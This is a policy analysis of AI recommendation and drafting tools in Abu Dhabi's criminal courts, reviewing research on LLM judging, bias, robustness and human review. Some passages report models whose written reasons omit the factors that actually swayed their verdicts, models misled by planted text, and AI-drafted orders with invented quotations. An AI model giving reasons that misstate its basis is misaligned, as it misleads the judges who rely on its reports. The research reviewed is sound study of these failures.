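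Deleting the housing data would solve the problem in this example, but a real file contains many other clues, such as an address, an employer or a nationality. A language model that reads the whole file can pick up any of them. If judges follow the recommendations, their sentences become training data for the next version, and the gap starts to look like settled practice. ADJD could look for such gaps before training a model, but it could not determine from statistics which court's sentence was right.

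### Language models that decide cases

A language model can take in an instruction, the whole case file and the legal passages the search found. It returns a recommendation, usually with a written explanation. The recommendation's measured accuracy depends on whether the tester compares it with the real judgment, an expert's answer or the letter of the law.

The instruction matters too, because deciding a case is a different task from predicting how judges would decide it. Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o how many of 25 federal judges would uphold a conviction in four versions of a case, which varied the precedent and the defendant's character. It answered 18 for three versions and 17 for the fourth, even though real judges had reacted strongly to the changes.

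Those predictions were a side test in the best-known comparison between a language model and judges. Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Saran used a language model to repeat an experiment that two other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges. The judges had acted as appeal judges in a war crimes case based on a real one from the former Yugoslavia. The defendant had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the judges had to decide whether he could be convicted only if he had directed his help specifically at the crimes. Half received a precedent that favoured upholding the conviction, and half received one that favoured reversing it. Some read that the defendant was remorseful and later worked for reconciliation, while others read that he was unrepentant and mocked the tribunal. This difference should not have affected the legal question.

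Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations. When the precedent favoured upholding the conviction of the remorseful defendant, the model upheld it every time, while the judges did so only 40% of the time. Overall, the model responded to the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, while the judges did the reverse. Law students who had taken the same test decided much as the model did. Posner and Saran take this as a sign that the model was the worse judge, since few people would prefer students to experienced judges. But the students may have been better at this task, which was to answer a narrow legal question with all the necessary materials provided.

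The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), gave GPT-5 a more ordinary case, a car accident dispute that 61 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The only question was whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Kansas capped compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000, and the victim's came to $750,000. Some judges had to follow a clear rule that the law of the state where the accident happened applies. Others had to apply a flexible standard that favors the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both people lived.

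GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time. The judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%. They seem to have avoided it, perhaps because they thought it unjust to a badly injured woman.

The difference between GPT-5 and the judges is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Averaged across the versions of the case, the judges gave the expected answer about 77% of the time under the clear rule and 45% under the flexible standard, although the groups were small. Posner and Saran argue that judges applying the standard can weigh other connections, such as where the accident happened, so some of the "errors" may have been legitimate decisions. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks.

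Both experiments tested only the last step of a judge's work. An earlier court had already established the facts, and lawyers for both sides had set out the arguments. A criminal judge in Abu Dhabi may have to decide whether a confession is genuine, and a model that applies a rule perfectly to agreed facts could still be poor at that. But there is strong evidence that recent models do the legal step well. Gemini 3 Pro also got every answer right, and newer models are now available.

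Following the law too strictly can also be a fault. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the rule against what seemed just in the circumstances. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to be just. Asking for reasons made little difference. For a tool like the Judicial Assistant, one sentence in the instructions, which the defendant will probably never see, could therefore shift the recommendations in a whole category of cases.

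In sentencing, a model has to choose a number, and the right number is unknown. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study accepted by the criminology journal Justice Quarterly, used the average of the judges' sentences as its benchmark. All the models tested came closer to that average than the judges did. According to the study's abstract, this suggests that well-instructed models can sentence more accurately than judges.

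The result is less impressive than it sounds, because any answer near the middle does well on such a test. If five judges give 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 months for the same theft, their average is 8 and they miss it by 2.4 months on average. A program that always answered 9 would miss by only 1 month. The average is a good benchmark if the judges' errors are independent, because harsh and lenient errors cancel out. If all five judges are too harsh on foreign workers, the average is too harsh as well, and a model gets the best score by matching that bias.

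### Changing facts that should not matter

Researchers can test for such bias without knowing the right sentence. They take a case, change one legally irrelevant detail, such as the defendant's sex, and check whether the recommendation changes.

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested on a large scale whether legally irrelevant details change the sentences that language models recommend. They created 177,100 versions of 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments by changing details of the defendant, the victim, the lawyers, the judge or the procedure. They left out combinations where the detail could matter in law, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. With random variation set to a minimum, changing a detail altered the recommended sentence more than 15% of the time on average. Some of this was noise, since a model can give two answers to the same text, but 14 of the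 15 models in the main test showed systematic bias that chance could not explain.

The biases often matched those that other studies had found in real courts. Where the defendant's sex made a difference, the models generally gave women shorter sentences, and where household registration did, they tended to give people registered in rural areas longer ones. The models that predicted real sentences more accurately were also more biased, as with the housing predictor above. But sexual orientation also affected some models' sentences, even though Chinese judgments rarely mention it, so some of the bias must have come from text other than judgments.

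Hu and colleagues mostly tested small and medium models without step-by-step reasoning, and those models missed the real sentence by more than five years on average. They were too inaccurate for any court to use in sentencing, whether or not they were biased. Newer models are much more accurate, but their errors are still serious. On one set of Chinese cases, Chen and colleagues measured an error of 33 months for GPT-4o and 15 months for GPT-5.2.

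A model that never changes its answer can pass a test that makes only irrelevant changes to a case, so Chen and colleagues also changed facts that should matter, for example by turning an intentional act into a negligent one. GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 out of 1 for changing its choice of statutes when it should, and LexGuard scored 0.84. In cases that required distinguishing between easily confused offences, such as theft and fraud, GPT-5.2 picked exactly the right articles 59% of the time and LexGuard 89%.

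Misleading text caused far more trouble. When the researchers added text such as references to laws that did not apply or irrelevant expert opinions, GPT-5.2 kept exactly the same set of statutes only 6% of the time, and LexGuard 26%. This measure is strict, because adding a single article counts as a change. The researchers also designed the text to mislead, but a real criminal file can easily contain a police report that cites the wrong article, and the defence and prosecution both write to persuade.

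Instructing a model to adopt a personality can also introduce bias. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) had 20 models play American jurors with different backgrounds and collected 432,000 decisions. The simulated jurors were generally harsher towards defendants whose background was the opposite of their own. Abu Dhabi's courts have no juries, and a court tool has no reason to imitate a person with political views. But developers often tell a model to act as an experienced judge, and they should test how that instruction affects its recommendations.

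### Templates and generated reasons

The simplest drafting software fills data into a template. Someone writes the fixed text once, with gaps for the name, case number, charge, article and sentence. The template can also include optional paragraphs, such as one on earlier convictions that appears only if the defendant has any. ADJD's 2022 programme, which entered data into draft judgments, worked at least partly this way. If a date is wrong, the cause is a wrong entry in the database or a faulty rule in the template, and a clerk can find it. But every judgment reads the same. That may be acceptable for a speeding fine, but in the phone case the court has to explain why it believed a confession that the defendant withdrew, and nobody can write that explanation in advance.

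A language model can write the judgment. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "simulated judgments" for this kind of court work, in which a model contributes to the judge's opinion but the judge still controls the decision and is responsible for it. This could save a lot of time in a long case. In the legal journal *Judicature*, a US federal judge described testing how well generative AI could find documents and summarise testimony from a trial. The trial, over a Texas election law, had about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. Such work is easier to check than a finding of guilt because each summary can be compared with the transcript.

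Generated reasons can attribute conclusions to the court that the judge has not reached, a risk that templates largely avoid. A model trained on thousands of judgments will readily write that the court found a witness convincing or was satisfied that the confession was voluntary. Both statements are false if the judge has not yet considered the matter. They look like standard phrases, so a judge who checks every date and citation could easily leave them in.

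A sensible design would use both methods. A template would supply the formal parts, the model would summarise the evidence with a link to each document, and the software would leave the findings on credibility and intent blank for the judge to fill in. The judge would then have to decide those points before the draft was complete, much as Shenzhen's judges decide first. This would save less time than having the software produce a finished draft.

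### Whether the reasons explain the decision

A model that recommends a conviction can also write reasons for it, but those reasons may not have produced the recommendation. The software might have arrived at a sentence of 8.3 months because of the defendant's housing, then written two pages on the seriousness of theft by employees. A judge who read those pages would be checking an argument that played no part in the result.

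There is some evidence that this happens. After GPT-4o upheld the remorseful defendant's conviction every time, Posner and Saran instructed it to decide like a legal realist, someone who gives weight to the practical and moral effects of a ruling. It still upheld the conviction, but wrote about the realities of modern warfare instead of relying mainly on precedent. When they asked the model to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, the defendant's character affected its answers, but it never mentioned this in its reasons.

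Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested more directly whether a model's verdict depends on the law. They gave open models the facts of a human rights case and asked whether the state had violated one article of the European Convention on Human Rights, then asked about a different article on the same facts. The models nearly always named the article they were asked about, but for the main pair of articles the verdict changed only 31% to 59% of the time, depending on the model.

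Sometimes the verdict should stay the same, because a state can violate both articles or neither. In a similar test on contracts, Sadhu and colleagues therefore picked out the cases where the correct answers differed. A model that understood the contract and relied on the clause it named would have changed its answer every time, but the models did so in only 50% to 67% of cases. The models were fairly small and each was tested on only 12 such contracts, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how a current system would perform. The researchers also tried to detect when a model's answer became fixed internally, and found that this never happened before it had named the law. That is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which the model decides first and looks for a law afterwards. But the instructions required the models to name the law, and most did so in their opening sentence,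 so the timing is only weak evidence either way.

The reply to all this is that a judge can test written reasons whoever wrote them. An appeal court checks whether the evidence supports the findings and the law supports the result, not what the trial judge was thinking. If every step holds, the judgment is sound, even if its author reached the answer by intuition and filled in the steps later. Human judges are no more open about their reasoning. The defendant's character influenced the 31 federal judges in the war crimes experiment, but none of them mentioned it. Three of them wrote reasons that supported the opposite of their decision, which GPT-4o never did in 100 runs.

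Paar (2026) argues in *Justice Not Found* that software can sound like a judge without being able to do a judge's job, because judging involves more than producing text. This objection is strongest where the stated reasons fit more than one outcome. It is weaker on whether the defendant worked for the shop owner, because the judge can settle that by checking the employment contract. But a paragraph about how he breached his employer's trust supports a prison term of 6 months as well as one of 8. The judge could check every line of that paragraph, find no error, and still approve a term that was two months longer because of where the defendant lived.

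ADJD can run the same case again with a different address or nationality and compare the recommendations, which it couldn't do with a human judge, who would remember the file. These tests would reveal influences that the written reasons leave out, provided ADJD runs them on many cases and on the model version its judges use. Experts can also grade the steps leading to the recommended sentence. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026), three legal experts rated the sentencing factors that a model had extracted from 200 cases, and another model's ratings agreed with the experts' about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Automated grading could therefore cover far more cases than experts have time to read, but it would check only whether the model listed the right factors, and the sentence could still depend on something else.

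### What consistency is worth

The consistency that ADJD promises is desirable because evidence suggests that irrelevant circumstances can affect judges' decisions. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study of Louisiana judges, who gave young offenders longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. It also cites a finding that parole boards became less generous as a session went on and recovered after a meal break, along with a reply arguing that the study had overlooked other factors. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) mentions evidence that a temperature rise of 10°F reduced favourable decisions by 6.55%. A recommendation unaffected by such circumstances would at least give judges a fixed point to compare their own view with.

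Models vary less than people, as Katz and Zamir found, but they are not always consistent. Posner and Saran cite tests in which older models often gave different answers to the same legal question, in up to half of all queries for some models. A court can reduce this problem by running each case several times and showing the judge how far the answers differ. A case where the model recommends conviction six times out of ten needs more attention than one where it does so every time, and the judge could not tell the two apart from a single draft.

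A consistent system can also repeat the same mistake in every case. In the car accident experiment, GPT-4.1 gave the expected answer 50% of the time, and the judges gave it 52% of the time. But GPT-4.1 was right every time under the flexible standard and wrong every time under the clear rule. It seems to have applied the law of the state where both people lived, whatever the rule required.

When judges make different errors, people in the same position get different results. This is unfair, but lawyers can notice that one circuit convicts where another acquits, somebody can appeal, and the Court of Cassation can settle the question. If every circuit follows the same wrong recommendation, there is no difference to notice, and the higher courts may also miss the error if they use the same system.

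Once found, a repeated error is easier to fix in software than among several hundred judges, who would take much longer to retrain. One change to the software corrects every later case, and if ADJD has kept the recommendations, it can list the past cases it needs to reopen. To find such errors, ADJD could have judges decide a small random share of cases without seeing a recommendation. Comparing these decisions with the others would show where the software and the judges disagree, and the next version could be trained on the independent decisions as well as its own output.

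Updates create another kind of inconsistency. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 a few months apart in 2025, and under the clear rule they gave opposite answers in every version of the car accident case. If a court had switched between them overnight, identical cases would have received opposite recommendations on consecutive days, although the law had not changed. ADJD should therefore run a fixed set of old cases through every new version before judges use it, and have judges review each case where the recommendation changes.

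## Human review of what the system proposes

ADJD's main safeguard against all these errors is that a prosecutor or judge makes the final decision and can reject what the system proposes. How well this protects a defendant depends on how many of the system's mistakes the reviewer notices and corrects.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the Judicial Assistant drafts a conviction in the phone case. The draft relies on the shop assistant's confession but leaves out that he later withdrew it. It reads well, and every citation is correct. To notice the omission, the judge has to read the records of questioning, which takes time and requires access to the whole file. A summary by the same software would probably leave out the withdrawal too. The judge also has to know that a withdrawn confession raises a legal question, look up the rule outside the draft, and be willing to discard a finished judgment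 and write another, even if colleagues are closing cases faster.

Reviewers at a court in Los Angeles have too little time for each case. Each year they check up to 30,000 requests for default judgments (rulings against people who have not responded to a claim) in debt cases. They spend about four minutes on each case and have to verify more than a dozen requirements in a file that averages 55 pages, which leaves a little over four seconds a page.

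Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. In 4% of them, a major defect, such as the creditor having sued too late, should have prevented the judgment. In 10% the amount should have been lower, and 32% contained errors that the creditor should have had to correct first. In a sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the grounds that the researchers checked, although six had major defects. The law students who checked the cases for the audit took 14 minutes per case on average.

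The creditors made these errors, and no AI was involved. But the reviewers were in much the same position as a judge with a draft judgment, because they had a document that looked complete and nobody on the other side to point out its mistakes.

### How many wrong drafts get through

If *n* is the number of drafts, *e* the share that contain a serious error, and *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, the number of wrong drafts that become decisions is:

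$$n \times e \times (1 - c)$$

The table applies this to 10,000 drafts. All the values are illustrative.

| Share of drafts with an error | Wrong drafts | Get through if reviewers catch 90% | Get through if they catch 70% | Get through if they catch 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| 5% | 500 | 50 | 150 | 250 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 300 | 500 |

A better tool can lead to worse results if people trust it more. Suppose an early version makes an error in 10% of 10,000 drafts, and wary judges catch 80% of the errors, so 200 get through. An update halves the error rate to 5%, but judges relax and catch only half of the errors, so 250 get through.

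Faster handling can have the same effect. Suppose a careful review takes an hour and catches 80% of errors, while a quick one takes 20 minutes and catches 50%. If 5% of the 10,000 drafts are wrong, careful review misses 100 of them and quick review misses 250. Quick review saves about 6,700 hours in total, or roughly 44 hours for each additional wrong decision. A court might accept that for small fines but is unlikely to accept it for prison sentences.

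A single value for *c* hides large differences between types of error. Suppose that of 500 faulty drafts, 250 contain an invented citation and 250 contain a wrong finding about the defendant's intent. If reviewers catch 95% of the first type and 30% of the second, about 188 faulty drafts get through, 175 of them with the wrong finding about intent. A court that measured only how well its judges catch invented citations would overestimate how many faulty drafts its review catches.

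The right baseline is the error rate of judges working without the tool. If they would decide 300 of the same 10,000 cases wrongly, a tool that leads to 250 wrong decisions is an improvement, even if human review of its proposals is mediocre.

### Judges who were given risk scores

Most research on real judges who receive algorithmic advice concerns risk scores, which estimate how likely a person is to miss a court date, for example. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require a cash deposit. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime, and a second formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

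Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. The judge required no deposit in 74.4% of cases when given the scores and 74.8% when not, so the scores had almost no effect on how often the judge required a deposit overall.

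The tool's recommendations changed some individual decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that the judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases after seeing it and in 69.9% without seeing it. The additional agreement did not make the decisions more accurate. Following the tool automatically would have been worse, largely because it recommended deposits for more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

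The 69.9% matters for interpreting any acceptance rate that ADJD might publish. If a court reported only the 75.5%, its judges would seem to follow the machine three times out of four, even though they would have made most of the same decisions without it.

One limit of the trial is that the judge received scores in only about half of the cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* used the Dane County data to simulate how features of a trial, such as how often each judge sees the advice, could change judges' behaviour and distort the result. A judge who gets a recommendation in every case may come to depend on it more.

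Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) is an observational study of past sentences. In response to the scores, judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low ones. But the tool produced no detectable improvement in public safety or fall in imprisonment, partly because judges systematically departed from it.

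Judges were lenient towards young defendants, for example, although the young are more likely to reoffend. That may have been deliberate, because a sentence reflects blame as well as risk. *Man and Machine* reports that judges' departures from the tool also led to longer sentences for Black defendants, which is much harder to defend. Judges' freedom to disagree with the tool let them take blame into account, but it probably also allowed bias.

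Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* examines whether 62 judges making bail decisions in a US city improved on an algorithm when they overruled it. The court assigned cases to judges at random. When overruling the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10%, about six judges, did better than the algorithm.

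The successful judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. They were much less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The less successful judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. This explanation is tentative because there were so few successful judges, but it suggests that letting judges overrule an algorithm does little good unless they can recognise when it is wrong.

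Other studies suggest that judges also consider how disagreeing with a recommendation could harm them. Albright compared Kentucky bail cases with and without an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed decisions even when predicted risk stayed the same, so the judges were reacting to more than new information about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to the judge, who can point to it if a released person commits a crime.

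In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova and her co-authors found something similar before elections. Judges about to face the voters became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct before trial hardly changed. Abu Dhabi's judges don't face elections, but they depend on the department for promotion. If judges have to explain overruling the Judicial Assistant but not accepting its proposal, that alone could discourage disagreement.

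Judges can also ignore a tool completely. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that criminal judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly disregarded the sentencing risk tool that the state introduced in 2020. This protects defendants from the tool's errors, but the court loses any benefit from it. *Man and Machine* concludes from the research as a whole that risk scores have had modest effects at most, and that there is little sign that judges rely on them too much.

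That conclusion may not apply to the Judicial Assistant, because a risk score covers only one question and leaves the judge to make the decision and write it up. A draft judgment already contains the decision, the findings and the reasons. Judges can ignore a score with no effort, but rejecting a draft can mean hours of writing, so they could easily rely on drafts more than they ever relied on scores.

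### Trials with language models

The largest trial of a language model in court took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. Of these judges, 1,197 got an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, 180 got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law instead, and 182 got only the general course. JudgeGPT is a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches about 129,000 judgments and statutes by keyword, gives the model the ten best-matching passages, and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open.

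Judges used it much more when they had specific training. After 40 weeks, they had sent more than 200 requests each, against fewer than 50 for judges who took the general course. The specific training covered the risk of invented citations and had judges practise checking answers against the sources. The training also shifted their requests towards improving and summarising text, and away from open legal questions, where errors are harder to catch.

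Courts with more trained judges closed more cases. A district where about 20% of judges had received the assistant and the training closed an estimated 1,848 more cases a year than it would have with none, an increase of 6.3% over the average. If those judges accounted for the whole increase, each closed nearly a third more cases. That is a surprisingly large effect when they sent the assistant about five requests a week, so some of the difference between districts may have another cause.

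Quality showed no sign of falling. Appeals per 1,000 closed cases went down very slightly. The researchers also had a language model compare judgments that the same judge wrote before and after the training. It rated the later judgment better in 59% of comparisons for judges with the assistant and specific training, compared with 42% for judges without the assistant. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about as often as they agreed with each other.

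Neither measure provides much evidence about *c*. A party appeals only if it notices a problem and can afford to pursue it. The language model compared the texts of the judgments, so a well-written judgment that misstated the evidence could have scored highly. Reversals by higher courts would be better evidence, but in Pakistan they may take several years.

In about a fifth of the requests in the chat records, Pakistan's judges handed over the substance of their work by asking the model to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order with little guidance. They did so on their own initiative, despite warnings. In another fifth, the judge seemed to have decided already and wanted help with the text. Nearly 60% of requests were for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. Recommending decisions and drafting judgments are official functions of Abu Dhabi's tool,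 so the share of requests that hand over the substance is likely to be higher there.

Worledge and colleagues tested a tool closer to the Judicial Assistant, since it recommends an answer on each point instead of waiting for questions. Their Default Assistant checks debt cases like those in the audit. For each legal requirement, it finds relevant passages in the file, confirms that the quotations appear there, and then writes a recommendation with the quotations beside it. The researchers had 66 law students review 12 cases each, with up to 10 minutes per case, and randomly gave some of the students the assistant.

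Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 26% faster. They gained most when the answer was a hard-to-find fact in a long file. For example, accuracy in identifying the date of the last payment rose from 78% to 88%. The assistant helped less when the task required more reasoning. Six cases lacked proof of who had owned the debt at each stage, and both groups rejected only half of them for that reason.

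The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, although they accepted some that students without it would have avoided. But they were only about one percentage point more accurate than the assistant alone, so they must also have made errors where it was right. The formula above leaves out these errors. If reviewers wrongly change 1% of the 9,500 good drafts in a batch of 10,000, they add 95 wrong decisions.

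This is encouraging evidence for AI in court, but it comes from a favourable task. Every requirement was on a checklist, and a quotation could usually settle whether the case met it. Whether the shop assistant meant to steal the phones is harder to settle that way. The reviewers were students with more time than the court's staff, and the debtors had not given a competing account of the facts.

### How a first number pulls a judge

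Even a judge who has plenty of time and reads the whole file may be influenced by seeing a recommendation first. Anchoring is the tendency for a first number to influence a later estimate, and automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The two can reinforce each other when a machine supplies the first number.

In 2006, the psychologists Englich, Mussweiler and Strack published a test of anchoring in sentencing. In one experiment, legal professionals rolled two dice and then chose a sentence. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports that the sentences moved towards the number rolled, even among experienced professionals, although the dice had nothing to do with the case. A recommendation from an official court system can surely influence a sentence too.

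It is less clear how large the effect would be in a real court, because the participants in the experiment decided a written case, without a hearing or a defendant whose life depended on the answer. But Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* describes an experiment with 167 US federal magistrate judges that also found anchoring. *Man and Machine* lists several others, along with a study of real sentencing records that suggests the same effect.

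A bigger limit on the comparison is that a dice roll contains no information about the case, while a recommendation may contain a lot. If the software is usually right, it is sensible for judges to move towards its answer, and their sentences will be better on average. Anchoring does harm when a judge moves just as far towards a bad recommendation as towards a good one.

Judges were also subject to anchoring before they used software. *Man and Machine* cites a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail, but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. An independent recommendation from the Judicial Assistant could weaken the prosecutor's influence, but if the prosecutor has used the same tool, the judge may get the same figure from both.

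*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment on how much AI advice influences pathologists. They made an estimate, saw an AI's advice and then estimated again. On a scale where 0 means keeping the first estimate and 1 means adopting the advice, the average was 0.51. A judge who behaved the same way and first considered 6 months for the phone theft would move to about 8 months after seeing a recommendation of 10. The advice had more influence when the pathologists were under time pressure, which supports the concern that faster handling lowers *c*.

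### Court orders with AI errors

Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that more than 60% of 112 US federal judges surveyed had used one of a set of popular AI tools in their judicial work at least once. In October 2025, two federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI in preparing orders that were full of errors. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, had written to both judges and released their answers on 23 October (Reuters, *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors*, 2025).

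The first case was a securities lawsuit against CorMedix in New Jersey. An intern for Judge Julien Neals used ChatGPT for legal research, and the opinion of 30 June 2025 contained quotations that did not appear in the cases it cited. The second was a temporary restraining order that Judge Henry Wingate's court in Mississippi issued on 20 July. A law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft it, and the order referred to parties, allegations and quotations that had nothing to do with the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI*.

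Both judges said that drafts in their offices normally go through several rounds of review, including citation-checking software, but that an early draft had reached the public record by mistake before that review. Wingate called the mistake "a lapse in human oversight". Neither judge explained how it was possible to publish an unreviewed draft.

In both cases, lawyers for one of the parties reported the errors. This took 22 days in New Jersey, while the Mississippi court replaced its order after three days. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that Neals's corrected opinion reached the same result as the first, so the errors did not change who won at that stage.

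Judge Neals (2025) responded by putting his ban on generative AI in legal research and drafting into writing and strengthening the review of opinions. The intern had broken the ban when it was only a spoken rule, so the stronger review is probably the more important change. Judge Wingate (2025) now has a second clerk independently review every draft before he sees it, and his staff must attach a printed copy of every cited case to the final draft.

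Wingate's printing rule makes it very hard to cite a case that doesn't exist. But many of the errors in his order were about people and statements, and the second clerk can catch those only by carefully comparing the draft with the case file.

Guidance for all federal courts went out on 31 July 2025, after both orders. It recommends that users independently verify everything AI produces and warns against leaving decisions to AI, according to a letter to Grassley from the Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025). A platform like Abu Dhabi's could enforce part of this by withholding a judgment until a judge had confirmed each finding, which would have stopped both American drafts. But it could not detect whether the judge had checked the findings or had only clicked the button.

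### Designs that may help

The court could have judges record a decision before they see the recommendation. Shenzhen's judges decide before the model writes reasons, and US District Judge Xavier Rodriguez told Minnesota Lawyer that he sometimes uses AI to draft a ruling after he has made up his mind, in areas of law he knows well. Neither example shows whether the practice leads to better decisions. The pathologists also recorded an estimate first, and on average they still moved halfway towards the advice. But with a first decision on record, the court can at least see how far the judge moved and whether the change was an improvement.

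Recording a view first also takes time. If the judge has to read the whole file and decide before seeing the tool's output, the tool can speed up only the writing. ADJD could require this step where a person may go to prison and skip it for minor fines.

A second option is to show the source beside each claim, as the Default Assistant does. This option has the best evidence, although the trial compared the whole assistant with no assistant and so didn't isolate the effect of the quotations. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers, while explanations that people could check against evidence reduced the problem. They also cite an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting in legal complaints saved 30% of the time with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor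 quality. These findings are a reason for the Judicial Assistant to take judges to the relevant page of the file instead of summarizing it.

Sources beside each claim help the judge check what the draft says, but they don't reveal omissions. A draft could omit the withdrawn confession and still have a perfect quotation next to every sentence. To help the judge look for omissions, the software could also list the documents in the file that the draft never cites. None of the trials described here tested such a list.

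The 188 debt cases show that random audits can find errors, but no trial has tested whether they make judges more careful. Audits don't have to be large. If experts re-examined 300 randomly chosen judgments and found no serious error, the true rate of serious errors would probably be below 1%. The experts would need to work from the full file without seeing the system's recommendation, or they could be anchored by it in the same way as the judge.

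An audit of final judgments alone can't measure *c*, because judges have already removed the errors they caught. If ADJD keeps the original drafts, auditors can count the errors in them and check how many remain in the final judgments. ADJD could also plant errors in drafts for closed cases and use those drafts to train reviewers, which would measure how many errors each type of reviewer catches without putting any defendant at risk.

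The last option is to publish how often judges overrule the system. This would be cheap, but a low rate alone would not show whether judges had checked the drafts. The Dane County trial shows how to make the figure more useful by comparing it with how often judges disagree with a recommendation they haven't seen. Even then, a high rate isn't necessarily good, since most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study got worse results by overruling the algorithm than they would have by following it.

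No study described here tested the effect of publishing these rates. The election study is a warning, because public scrutiny changed what judges did without improving the results. Publishing rates for each type of case would probably be safer than publishing them for each judge, because judges might start aiming for a number that looks normal.

ADJD could test several of these designs on its own cases. Dane County ran its trial using only the last digit of a case number. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a similar trial in four Utah counties, where judges decided from electronic files without a hearing, which is closer to how a judge would review a draft. ADJD could show half of its judges the recommendation at once and the other half only after they had recorded their own view, then compare how often the appeal courts change each group's decisions. Its appeals took 26 days on average in 2025,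 so it could have an answer within months, whereas Pakistan may have to wait years.

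## What a defendant can know and challenge

Suppose a judge who used the Judicial Assistant convicts the shop assistant of stealing the three phones and sends him to prison. No published rule requires anyone to tell him about the software or gives him a clear right to see what it recommended. He can appeal, but he will probably succeed only against mistakes visible in the judgment. ADJD may have stricter internal rules, but it does not appear to have published any.

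### Whether anyone has to tell him

In March 2026 the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice found no UAE law on AI in criminal proceedings, and no public legislation or guidance on whether litigants and their lawyers would learn that AI tools were used in their case. No such law or guidance seems to have appeared by early December.

The biggest legal change since then came on 14 June, when the UAE announced a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data. According to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), it can propose legislation and is meant to keep federal and local digital projects coherent. But Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority* says its power to ensure compliance covers "federal entities", and ADJD belongs to an emirate. Thomson Reuters' *UAE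 Legal Developments* (2026) lists the new authority and a federal framework for agentic AI among the changes up to June, and neither item is specific to courts.

ADJD's own rules would matter more. Its AI committee discussed operational controls in June, Gulf News reported, but no text has followed. The controls could require a note in the file whenever a judge uses the tool, or they could cover only passwords and data storage.

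ADJD could probably introduce a duty to notify defendants without waiting for a new federal law. *Federal Decree-Law No. (38) of 2022 Promulgating the Criminal Procedures Law* (UAE Legislation, 2022) directs the heads of the federal and local judicial authorities to issue the decisions needed to implement the law. The law already has a part on information technology, which deals mainly with remote hearings. A UAE Ministry of Justice guide to those hearings instructs courts to give the parties enough notice, record the hearing and provide channels that protect the right of defence. The guide isn't an ADJD document, but it shows that UAE authorities can write such safeguards. Unlike a remote hearing, a drafting tool is used in the judge's office, where the defendant cannot see it.

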